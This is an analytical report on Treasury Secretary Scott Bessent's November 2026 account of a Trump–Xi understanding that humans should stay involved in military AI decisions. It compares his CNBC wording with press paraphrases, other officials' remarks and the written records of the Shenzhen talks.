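# Scott Bessent's account of a Trump–Xi understanding on military AI

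## The Shenzhen talks and the terms needed to follow them

On 20 November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told the business channel CNBC that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI). The two presidents had met the day before in Shenzhen, a city in southern China.

In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report for Reuters that Bessent ranked the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. It would go further than the affirmation that Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent was describing it in a television interview, so "understanding" is a safer word than "agreement" because it leaves open whether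 either side is bound.

### Four meetings in one year

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and a fourth meeting is due. Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first by a US president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). At the banquet on 14 May, he invited Xi to the White House for 24 September. Xi came for what CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) called a three-day summit, where the two governments agreed, among other things, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

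The Shenzhen meeting was smaller. Trump was in the city for the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies, on 18 and 19 November, and he and Xi talked for about an hour on the second day, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In his opening remarks alone, Trump brought up Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the trade balance and American farmers, and the Chinese account adds Taiwan, drugs, migration and online fraud. The presidents had many subjects to cover, so anything they said about military AI was probably brief. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also held separate talks with both of them in Shenzhen, but Bessent's remark concerned only Trump and Xi.

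The fourth meeting should come in mid-December, when the G20 group of large economies holds its leaders' summit in Miami. Trade is the main unfinished business. The two governments have proposed but not completed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. The summit is also the next obvious occasion for the presidents to put the understanding in writing, if they want to.

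The two countries have held these talks while competing over the same technology. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on the advanced chips that train and run AI models. Chinese companies had been able to rent such chips in data centres outside China. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department also extended licensing to five more countries. China can still buy one fairly strong American chip, Nvidia's H200, under licence, though Bessent said on CNBC that Chinese orders had been few. Each side has told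 its own public that it is in the stronger position. Bessent called the United States "the undisputed leader" in AI while he was in Beijing in May. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was pulling ahead. Neither president has shown any wish to slow down, and both have rebuffed calls from within the US technology industry to do so, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

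### Why a Treasury Secretary speaks about military AI

Bessent's standing to report the understanding comes from his role in negotiations with China, though one would expect such news from a defence or foreign minister rather than a Treasury Secretary. After a round of tariff talks in Geneva in May 2025, the two governments named Vice Premier He Lifeng to continue the discussions for China, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to continue them for the United States. Bessent said he had met He Lifeng eight or nine times by the Beijing visit a year later.

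AI then became part of an agenda that these men already ran. On 14 May CNBC's presenters reported Bessent as saying that the two countries would create an AI safety protocol, according to a transcript from the podcast site StationLM. In September he said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China*, 2026). Days later Bessent and He opened the talks to prepare for Xi's visit, and CNA's *Top US, Chinese economic officials meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists AI and trade among the subjects. In the week before Shenzhen, Bessent also gave the speech on the purpose of the AI dialogue with China (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

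Bessent's department does some security work. He chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. But this has little to do with the conduct of war, and his responsibility for AI is also limited. When asked in May about sales of the H200 to Chinese firms, he replied that this was "a Commerce Department function".

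Bessent attended the meeting in Shenzhen. The Russian news site Life.ru's *Рубио, Бессент и Ван И за одним столом* (2026), which took the delegates' names from the broadcast of the meeting, placed Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick next to Trump. It also named White House chief of staff Stephen Miller, Greer, and ambassador to China David Perdue. On the Chinese side, it named Foreign Minister Wang Yi, senior Communist Party official Cai Qi, and Bessent's usual counterpart, He Lifeng. The Russian outlet AiF's *Раскрыты имена чиновников, сопровождавших Трампа на встрече с Си Цзиньпином* (2026) also lists Bessent, Rubio, and Lutnick as attending.

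Bessent can therefore speak as a witness to the talks, which makes his account stronger evidence than a secondhand briefing. However, the broadcast can only establish who sat at the table. The presidents may also have spoken apart from their delegations, and Bessent could have learned of the understanding from an account of that conversation. Life.ru's list also includes no defence minister or general from either country. Trump and Xi each head their own armed forces and can agree to such a thing without anyone's permission, but no one else on the list would be responsible for turning it into orders.

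### "Super intelligence"

On CNBC, Bessent said "SI", short for "super intelligence", where most people would say "AI". According to a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne (2026), "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology.

On 22 September 2026, the day of his speech to the United Nations General Assembly, Trump said that official US documents would use the term "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 29 September 2026). According to Mills (2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*), the order applies to official communications and to documents other than statutes, and it gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for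 federal law. The White House was still using "AI" in October (Scribner, 2026, *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"*), and some federal agencies were still using it in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Giella also gives the usual meaning of "superintelligence" among AI developers, a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The administration uses the word for AI in general, including the software a drone uses to recognise a tank. Anyone who reads "SI" in Bessent's remark in the developers' sense will wrongly conclude that the presidents were discussing machines cleverer than people, and that the understanding leaves out nearly everything armies use today.

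The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new name, "super intelligence", according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and CBS News. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the planned talks between the governments had become the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump made a weaker claim in a post on 25 September, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the name.

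The state news agency Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, carried by People's Daily Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), still uses "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump's. The name itself matters little, and a polite nod from Xi over dinner would be enough to explain the episode. But the White House announced that Xi had agreed to something about AI, and his own state media did not change their wording, which is a reason to look for Chinese confirmation of what Bessent said.

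### Readouts, fact sheets and joint statements

Governments leave several kinds of paper behind after a summit, and these differ in how much they prove about the other side.

A readout is a government's own written summary of a meeting. That government chooses what to include, and the other government does not sign it. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen talks is a readout. The White House released another in May after the first day in Beijing, and Fox News (2026) noted that it left out Taiwan, although Xi had warned Trump that mishandling the island could lead to a dangerous confrontation. A subject's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't discussed.

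The White House uses the term "fact sheet" for a list of what the administration says a meeting achieved. A fact sheet reads more like a record of decisions than a readout does, but it is also written by only one side. In its *Fact Sheet* of 17 May 2026, the White House wrote that Trump had "reached consensus" with Xi on several issues, including a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese side used nearly the same phrase. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine. A phrase that appears in both sides' documents is better evidence of agreement than a phrase that appears in only one, but the two sides may still understand it differently.

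A joint statement is a text that all the governments named in it have approved. The United States and China issued one after the Geneva talks of May 2025. In it, each committed to suspend part of its tariffs for 90 days. Neither government could later deny having agreed to the text, though it could still dispute what the words meant. A joint statement need not be a treaty, and many are not legally binding.

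### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Such weapons need not be new or advanced. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that Israel sold to China, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. A person decides to launch the Harpy, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. Software that analyzes images and recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, however advanced it is, because it doesn't carry out attacks.

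A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves the action. The same equipment can work with or without this approval. In one mode of the American Patriot air-defence system, a soldier has to approve each launch. In its automatic mode, the battery fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it, because there may be only seconds to respond.

In the sentences Reuters quoted, Bessent said that humans should be "involved" and used neither phrase. "Involved" describes the soldier who approves each launch, but it could be stretched to include the officer who switched the battery to automatic an hour earlier.

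## What Bessent said on CNBC

Bessent described the understanding on "Squawk Box", a CNBC morning programme for investors, on Friday 20 November. He had just returned from Shenzhen, and the presenters wanted to hear about chips and trade as well as AI. Press accounts of the understanding are based mainly on two sentences he said on the programme.

### The rest of the interview

Military AI was one of several subjects in the interview. Asked whether the talks with China had touched on Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia amid spying allegations involving a Chinese national, Bessent replied "No" and did not elaborate, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Was Not Mentioned in Latest Talks With China* (2026). When CNBC's Sara Eisen said that Nvidia had stopped selling its H200 chip to China, he answered that he did not expect the policy allowing such sales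 to change, according to now Finance's *貝桑:習特會未談及黃仁勳 H200晶片仍可售華* (2026).

Lawder and Chiacu also report Bessent saying that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on which chips China could buy, and that Chinese firms trying to build their own were "probably many years behind". Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between his department and Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, over chip restrictions. On CNBC he played these down and said that everyone in the administration was committed to following Trump's instructions.

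Bessent had less to report on trade, where he said the presidents had a "robust discussion" but gave no specifics. Officials had warned before the trip that they would not announce an agreement on the proposed tariff cuts. The understanding on military AI was therefore one of the few results from Shenzhen that he could present as settled, which gave him a reason to emphasize it whether or not it was substantial.

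Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had a "discussion" about trade, and *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him using the same word about limiting the growth of nuclear weapons. About military AI, he said that they "agreed". He seems to have been distinguishing between subjects the presidents had discussed and one on which they had reached the same view.

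### Three wordings of the understanding

In the two sentences that Lawder and Chiacu quote, Bessent described the understanding three times and worded it differently each time.

| | Bessent's words | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision that AI makes, large or small |
| B | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major military actions |
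| C | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of major military operations |

A and B are the two halves of one sentence. C comes from a separate remark about competition with China.

Bessent opens the sentence containing A and B by saying "I think it was very important that" the two presidents agreed. He was stressing the importance of the understanding and described its content along the way, whereas someone reciting agreed terms would normally start with the terms. The words "always", "any" and "major" may therefore be Bessent's own, chosen on live television, rather than Trump's and Xi's.

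Bessent's "I think" applies only to the importance of the agreement, so it does not weaken his report that there was one. Someone who says "I think it's important that she resigned" has no doubt that she resigned.

Bessent said the presidents agreed that humans should be involved, which could mean that they share this opinion or that they promised to act on it. People often report shared opinions this way, but they also use the same wording for decisions, as when a committee agrees that the membership fee should rise. In the quoted sentences, Bessent mentioned no order to either country's forces, no deadline, and no way for one side to check on the other.

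The three wordings also differ in scope. A includes both "always" and "any", so it covers a routine decision by the software on a single drone as well as the opening of a war. B and C apply only to what is "major", which Bessent did not define in either sentence. He may have meant B as an extra, stricter rule for the gravest cases, or as an explanation of A, in which case the understanding was only ever about major actions. C favours this narrower reading, because he left out the broad rule when he returned to the subject, but it isn't strong evidence, since people often shorten things when they repeat themselves.

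C is the safest version to rely on because A and B each imply it. An AI system that launched a major operation with no human involved would be making a military decision without a human, contrary to A, and acting autonomously in a major action, contrary to B. Whichever version is closest to what the presidents said to each other, Bessent's account supports at least the claim that a person should have some part in launching a major operation. How much that would rule out in practice depends on what counts as "major" and as "involved".

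Bessent introduced C with the odd phrase "when it says that both sides agree". People usually say "it says" of something written, so a listener could have thought he was quoting a document. Faisal noted on 21 November that neither side had released a joint statement or treaty text on the subject. Bessent may have had an internal paper in mind, but one pronoun in a live interview is poor evidence that such a paper exists. He also switched from saying that the two presidents "agreed" to saying that "both sides agree". The second wording sounds more like two governments with a settled position, but he was probably speaking loosely here too.

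### Setting the understanding apart from the race

On CNBC Bessent also said that American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. He called this the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. Viewers might wonder why the United States would agree with China on how to use AI in war if Chinese AI is a danger it must stay ahead of.

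Bessent began his answer with "But" and said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The quotation alone does not show whether a presenter had pressed him on this point or he was anticipating the objection.

He did not explain his reasoning in the quoted remarks, but it is easy to infer. The race is to build the most capable systems, and the understanding concerns the role people play when armed forces use them. A government can want the better system and still want one of its own officers to approve a major attack. It also benefits if its rival does the same, since an attack the rival launched without a human decision would be dangerous for both countries, whichever had the better technology.

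Competition and the understanding are less separate than he made them sound. Human approval takes time, and some of the military value of AI lies in speed, as with a Patriot battery in its automatic mode. Commanders who expected to lose a fast exchange would be under pressure to remove people from more decisions, especially if they thought the other side had already done so. Competition could therefore gradually weaken the understanding, even though the two have different subjects.

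During the Beijing visit in May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would discuss "guardrails", meaning limits on how people use AI, "because the Chinese are substantially behind us", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). He added that China nevertheless had a very advanced AI industry. In May the American lead was part of his reason for talking at all, but in November he said that competition had no bearing on what the talks had produced.

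Both statements can be true. A government might be willing to negotiate only when it is ahead and still agree to a rule that suits it whoever is ahead. But if American willingness does depend on having the lead, a Chinese breakthrough would strain the understanding. Bessent did not address that possibility on CNBC.

Lawder and Chiacu's paraphrase is firmer than the quotation. They wrote that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, which is a forecast, but they quoted Bessent saying only that competition was a different matter. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, which carried their story on 20 November, put the forecast in its subheading, where the safeguards were "to remain despite competition for technological supremacy". Bessent may have made such a prediction in words that Reuters did not quote.

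### Differences between the published quotations

In A, the bdnews24 copy has "decisions that SI make makes", while the copy published the next day by the Singaporean site AsiaOne has "SI makes". The meaning is the same. Bessent may have stumbled and the reporters typed what they heard, or an editor may have corrected the verb and forgotten to delete the old one.

The slip helps show where other reports came from. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) also has "SI make makes". The Pakistani newspaper published its article within ten minutes of bdnews24 and followed the Reuters story almost point by point without naming Reuters. It almost certainly worked from an early copy of that story rather than from the broadcast. Its article is therefore not independent confirmation of what Bessent said, and counting the outlets that printed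 his words would exaggerate how many reporters had checked them.

A broadcaster's own transcript may also contain errors. CNBC (2026) labelled its transcript of another "Squawk Box" interview with Bessent, on 4 August, "unofficial". The recording is the best authority for a distinction as fine as "any" versus "major".

Faisal, writing for the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, makes one change to the quotation that matters. He starts it at "Humans should always be involved" and leaves out the opening about how important the agreement was. The words he prints match the Reuters text, but without the opening they look like a clause from an agreed document, and readers can't tell that Bessent was praising the understanding as he described it.

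A similar cut changed his remark about chips. In Lawder and Chiacu's version, he thought that "we are going to see" proper restrictions in place. The Associated Press story in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes him as saying "The proper chip restrictions are in place". Unless he made the point twice, the AP version turns his prediction into a statement of fact, and the headline's claim that no further restrictions are needed rests on that change.

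The Associated Press story also shows that newsrooms gave different weight to Bessent's remarks. PBS News put chips in the headline and the summary. EconoTimes and now Finance wrote about Huang and did not mention military AI. This suggests that the military AI remark took up little of the interview, even though it became an international headline, but it does not cast doubt on what Bessent said.

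### Paraphrases and headlines

In the first sentence of their Reuters report, Lawder and Chiacu changed Bessent's claim from military decisions that SI "makes" to military decisions that "use" artificial intelligence. When an officer orders a strike after reading a list of targets that software has drawn up, the decision uses AI, but the officer makes it. A rule requiring human involvement would change nothing in that case, because a human is already involved. When software chooses the target, the same rule would require someone to step in. The Reuters wording therefore applies the rule to far more decisions, and armed forces would already be complying in most of the added cases.

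The Reuters headline says "military AI decisions", which could mean either. It also replaces "SI" with "AI", which avoids the administration's confusing use of "super intelligence". Faisal kept "SI" but explained it as the administration's term for "advanced AI", which could lead readers to think simpler military software falls outside the understanding.

In the quoted sentences, Bessent said that the presidents "agreed" and that both sides "agree", but he did not call the result an agreement. Lawder and Chiacu called it that in their Reuters story, and The News International called it an "accord". Each noun makes it easier to imagine a document. The story's ranking of the agreement among the trip's major achievements is also a paraphrase, and the nearest quoted words are "very important". Military Times used that ranking as the summary line when it carried the story.

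Lawder and Chiacu's most consequential addition is that the agreement required human involvement "and other safeguards". They printed no quotation to show what those safeguards were. If Trump and Xi had settled on several, the understanding would be much more substantial than the quoted remarks suggest. The reporters may have been summarising something they did not quote, or they may have counted A as human involvement and B, the limit on autonomy, as the other safeguard. Without Bessent's words there is no way to tell, so the phrase is weak evidence for anything beyond A, B and C.

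Later reports repeated it anyway. The News International described the accord as "mandating human oversight and other protections". "Oversight" implies that someone supervises the system, which is more than being involved, and "mandating" implies an obligation that Bessent's "should" does not. The same article says American laboratories are "required to" keep their lead, where Reuters had written that they "needed to". The writer seems to have swapped in synonyms without noticing that some were stronger.

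Faisal went further than Bessent, writing in his headline that humans "Must Stay in Control", followed by "No Autonomous Strikes". Bessent had said "should" and "involved", and he had limited his remark about autonomy to major military actions. A strike can be a single missile, so the headline rules out much that Bessent's remark did not. The word "control" may have come from China, because Faisal's article also quotes Xi saying that AI should remain "under human control". If so, the headline combines the words of two officials speaking on different occasions, and readers would take the result for a term of the agreement. Later in the article, Faisal wrote more carefully that neither side had explained how it would enforce the commitment.

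By 28 November, TechRadar, a consumer technology site, had covered the story in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Someone "in charge" of a system has authority over it, which someone merely "involved" may not have. The headline also omits the words "Bessent says", which ended the Reuters headline, and so presents one official's account of a private conversation as an established fact about two presidents.

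TechRadar's other headlines for the article do not agree with one another. In the Apple News version, the US government says that Trump and Xi "both believe" humans should be involved in military decisions made by AI. This is close to A, and "believe" could mean that the presidents shared an opinion without promising anything. The browser title is closer to B and C, but it refers to "strikes" instead of actions or operations and adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The social media summary describes humans staying "in the loop" on major decisions. Strictly defined, that phrase sets a tighter requirement than any Bessent described.

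## What Trump, Bessent and Chinese officials said around it

Trump talked about AI on television on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and he took questions at the White House a few hours after Bessent's CNBC interview. Bessent gave more interviews that weekend. If any of these remarks mentioned weapons or armed forces, the evidence for the understanding would no longer be limited to a few sentences from one official.

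### Trump's position before he met Xi

Trump spoke against making AI rules with China well before he flew to Shenzhen. At the launch of a government website in Washington, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology because that would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he said SI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports both remarks and cites a Bloomberg report that he expected no new limits from the summit.

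The two governments nevertheless agreed at that summit to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump may not have thought of a channel as a change, or his officials may have been agreeing to more than he said publicly. Either way, his public remarks were a poor guide to what the governments were arranging, so if he didn't mention something, that is only modest evidence that it didn't happen.

On 19 November, before meeting Xi, Trump told an APEC gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. He also said AI's harmful aspects needed careful management, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which drew on an AFP report. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation as China's Xi calls for* (2026) contrasted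 his speech with Xi's appeal for AI to stay under human control.

The speech does not contradict Bessent's account. Trump objected to worldwide rules that might hold back the technology, and a promise between two presidents about who approves an attack would not slow any American laboratory.

### "Minimum guardrails"

After the talks, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI and agreed they both had "a strong interest" in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition".

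The summary at the top of the BigGo article implies that the presidents had not defined superintelligence. According to the main text, they had not defined "minimum". The main text is more reliable because it includes the quotations, and it casts more doubt on Bessent's claim. The presidents could have agreed on a rule about superintelligence without defining it, but if they had not discussed what the minimum guardrails were, it is hard to see how they had agreed on any particular one.

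Trump's remark to NBC is harder to reconcile with Bessent's account than anything else he said. Keeping a human involved in launching a major military operation is about as minimal as a guardrail can be, and it is already fairly specific. If Trump had agreed on it with Xi that day, it would have been the obvious example to give NBC. He may have been thinking only of safety rules for companies and have regarded the military point as separate, closer to the talk about nuclear weapons that Bessent also mentioned. He may also just have been vague, as people often are in short interviews. Taken at face value, though, his remark means that he and Xi found they felt the same way and left the content for later.

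Trump's remark is also broader than Bessent's. "Guardrails" could include limits on cyberattacks or on the release of dangerous models, and the quoted words don't refer specifically to the military.

BigGo's headline says the two leaders agreed on guardrails, and its first sentence says they agreed to "establish" them. In the quotations, however, Trump used "agreed" only about their interest in the subject, and he introduced the guardrails with "we think it's good". His exact words are also uncertain. BigGo's article converts dollar amounts into yen, which suggests a Japanese original, so Trump's words may have been translated into Japanese and back into English. The article also says that the presidents agreed to maintain the tariff truce, but Lawder and Chiacu reported after the trip that its fate was still undecided. The gist of the NBC interview is probably right, but the recording is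 needed to support any argument that depends on the word "minimum".

### "Reasonable" rules

Trump gave a similar account to Fox News, saying that he and Xi both favoured regulation aimed at safety and planned to work together on reasonable rules for AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026), which carried a report by the Dutch news agency ANP. News Made Clear reported the same remarks, citing Reuters. Both reports describe the rules as something the two countries will work on, and neither mentions the military.

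Trump also used the word "reasonable" about AI regulation at home. When asked about working with Democrats on it, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards, but he objected to measures that he said would destroy trillions of dollars in value. He was talking about what the law should require of companies. If he meant the same kind of rule when he spoke of working with Xi, the Fox interview and Bessent's remark were about different things, and the interview is not evidence for or against the understanding.

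Trump may have given Fox one interview or two. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release dated 19 November, promotes a live Fox interview from Shenzhen that aired "last night", which was Wednesday in Washington. ANP dated the remarks about reasonable rules to Thursday. Both could refer to the same interview, since Wednesday evening in Washington is Thursday morning in Shenzhen.

Bessent said on CNBC that Jensen Huang had not come up in the talks. Trump told Fox that he and Xi had not talked at length about Nvidia or about Huang's ties to an alleged Chinese spy, which leaves room for a brief mention. The difference may come from loose wording or from the Dutch paraphrase. Still, two members of the same delegation described a simple matter slightly differently within about a day, which is a reason not to put much weight on whether Bessent said "any" or "major" when he recalled what the presidents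 had agreed.

### The White House press conference

Trump's best opportunity to confirm the claim was his press conference on the afternoon of 20 November, which lasted about 90 minutes. Bessent had made the claim on television that morning and was sitting in the room. A photograph in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) shows Rubio, who had also been at the table in Shenzhen, standing at the podium with Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

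*Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Trump spent much of his remarks celebrating the trip, presenting his three-way meeting with Xi and Putin as an unprecedented diplomatic triumph. He also defended his tariffs and argued for spending $50 billion on air traffic control. On AI, he talked mostly about keeping ahead. He said that the most advanced AI must stay in American hands, that the United States was ten years ahead of China in making chips, and that he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centres abroad.

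Trump probably did not explicitly confirm the claim at the press conference, though he may have touched on military AI in passing. Rainey does not list it among the main subjects, and Bragg's headline is about the tax. Reporters leave out most of what a president says in 90 minutes, so these omissions alone would prove little. But Reuters had based a headline on two sentences from Bessent, and the same statement from the president would have been bigger news. The copy of Lawder and Chiacu's story that AsiaOne published on Saturday, about half a day after the press conference, still attributes the agreement to Bessent and quotes Trump only on trade. A full transcript would show whether Trump confirmed it.

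Trump told the press conference that Xi had embraced the term "super intelligence". This went further than his September post about the name, although Chinese state media had still not used the term in reporting Xi's own remarks. If Trump mistook politeness about the name for acceptance, he or Bessent could have made the same mistake about a remark on weapons. The comparison is limited, because Xi had far more reason to be careful about his own armed forces than about an American president's name for a technology.

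### Bessent on "Face the Nation"

Bessent appeared on the CBS programme "Face the Nation" on Sunday 22 November. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) begins with the presenter, Margaret Brennan, asking about outages at large banks. *Sunday Talks*, by the blogger sundance (2026), reposts the exchanges that followed, on the stock market, data centres and Nvidia. Brennan did not ask about military AI in this first part of the interview, and it did not come up. That is weak evidence about whether Bessent still stood by the claim, and no evidence about what was said in the rest of the programme.

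In the interview, Bessent used "SI" in the administration's broad sense, for example when he blamed part of a fall in share prices on the Democrats' attitude to "the SI buildout".

Brennan asked Bessent how the policy on overseas data centres would work. Bessent said he had not spoken to the president about it, then said Trump was worried about losing data centres the way the United States had lost chip manufacturing. Brennan asked whether the policy reversed earlier American encouragement of data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Bessent said no, because Trump was talking about American companies.

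Bessent's explanation of what Trump meant may well have been correct, since Trump had spoken of American companies on Friday. But Bessent gave that explanation to a national audience based on having listened to Trump. He was better placed to report on the Shenzhen talks, which he had attended. Even so, if Trump and Xi had exchanged a few general words about keeping humans in control, Bessent might have added his own interpretation to his account.

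The data centre episode also makes it less likely that the White House had given Bessent a line to deliver on CNBC. Rainey reports that Trump announced the tax before discussing it with his staff. Officials who learned of a new tax at a press conference probably had no agreed wording on military AI either. Bessent was more likely passing on what he had heard, or thought he had heard, than giving a prepared statement.

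Brennan also reminded Bessent that, in a Fox interview the previous Sunday, he had spoken of a culture of non-compliance at Nvidia and the possibility that the company had pushed illicit sales. "I think the important word there is possibility," he answered, relying on a qualifying word when questioned about his earlier remarks. Lawder and Chiacu record no comparable question about military AI, so he has not had to say whether he meant "always" and "any" literally or whether the important word was "major".

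Bessent's 21 November interview with Newsmax was not checked for this comparison, nor were any separate remarks by Rubio, the defence secretary or Greer, so they are not treated as evidence for or against his account. A search found no remarks by Trump to reporters on the flight home.

### The Chinese side

Nieuws.nl quotes a 19 November statement by the Chinese embassy in Washington that the two countries must communicate and coordinate more closely, prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. News Made Clear traces these points to the embassy's published account of the meeting, which attributes them to Xi. The statement is therefore part of China's written record rather than a separate account by a Chinese official. The embassy issued it the day before Bessent spoke, so it cannot be a response to him.

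The statement suggests one way the understanding could have come about. Xi may have appealed for human control of AI in general, and Trump may have agreed, perhaps giving weapons as an example. Bessent could then have reported the exchange in military terms. News Made Clear notes that the Chinese account contains no specific new AI rules, which fits such an exchange better than a negotiated commitment.

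A reply from a Chinese spokesperson would be better evidence than another American interview. Any reporter could use the foreign ministry's regular briefings or the defence ministry's monthly one to ask whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described. The briefings held since 20 November have also not been searched, so someone may already have asked. An answer might not settle much, because Chinese spokespeople often refer journalists back to the published readout without confirming or denying anything beyond it. China had also said that the two governments would hold their next exchange on AI in November, and an account of that meeting might mention the military point.

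### One government's witnesses

Trump, Bessent and the Chinese embassy all support the claim that the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Bessent also say the two men held the same view about some kind of limit. Only Bessent says the limit concerned military decisions, so the most important point rests on his account alone, no matter how often the press has repeated it.

Even on the broader point, Trump and Bessent's agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, because both men could have made the same mistake. They sat on the same side of the table and presumably heard Xi through the same interpreter, so a translation that made a polite phrase sound too strong would have misled them both. Bessent also works for Trump and may have formed his impression from what Trump told him afterwards. Both men wanted the trip to look productive. Confirmation from a Chinese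 official would be stronger evidence, since that official would have had separate notes, a separate interpreter and no interest in making Trump's trip look good.

Still, Bessent probably did hear something in Shenzhen about humans and military decisions. Loyalty to Trump does not easily explain his account, because he could have made the trip sound successful by repeating the president's phrase about guardrails from the day before. Instead he named a narrower subject that Trump had not mentioned in the reported interviews. He also attributed a view to Xi, whose government could have contradicted him less than a month before the Miami summit. Trump's remark that they had not got into definitions suggests that the presidents discussed the subject briefly and left the details open.

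## What the written records of the talks say

Both governments published written material about Trump's visit to Shenzhen, which is harder to revise later than a remark on television. Neither the Chinese account of the talks nor the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day contains the point about military decisions. Whether any written record contains it also depends on the fact sheet the White House posted the next morning.

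### The documents of 19 and 20 November

The Chinese text of China's readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), is timestamped 16:20 on the website of the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the same afternoon the presidents met. The shorter of two English versions was on the Chinese government's website by 18:51, and the longer one appeared on Xinhua's site at 19:35. Between those two postings, the government's website published the full text of the three-country declaration, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

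The American document, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), is a White House fact sheet on Trump's whole four-day trip, which included the Philippines.

The APEC leaders ended their summit with a text called the Shenzhen Outlook, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Ng reports a 19 November statement by China's commerce ministry about the Board of Trade, which the US and Chinese governments set up after the May summit. The board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group was to meet soon. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) adds the ministry's description of the proposed tariff cuts, which still have to go through domestic procedures in each country.

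| Document | Issuer | Date | Content on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readout of the Trump–Xi talks, in Chinese and two English versions | China, through Xinhua | 19 November | Xi calls for human control of AI in general; nothing on the military |
| Declaration toward Peace | China, Russia and the United States | 19 November | None |
| Commerce ministry statements | China | 19 November for the Board of Trade | None in the reported parts, which concern trade |
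| Shenzhen Outlook | APEC leaders | End of the summit, 18–19 November | Not checked |
| Fact sheet on the Asia trip | White House | 20 November | Not checked |

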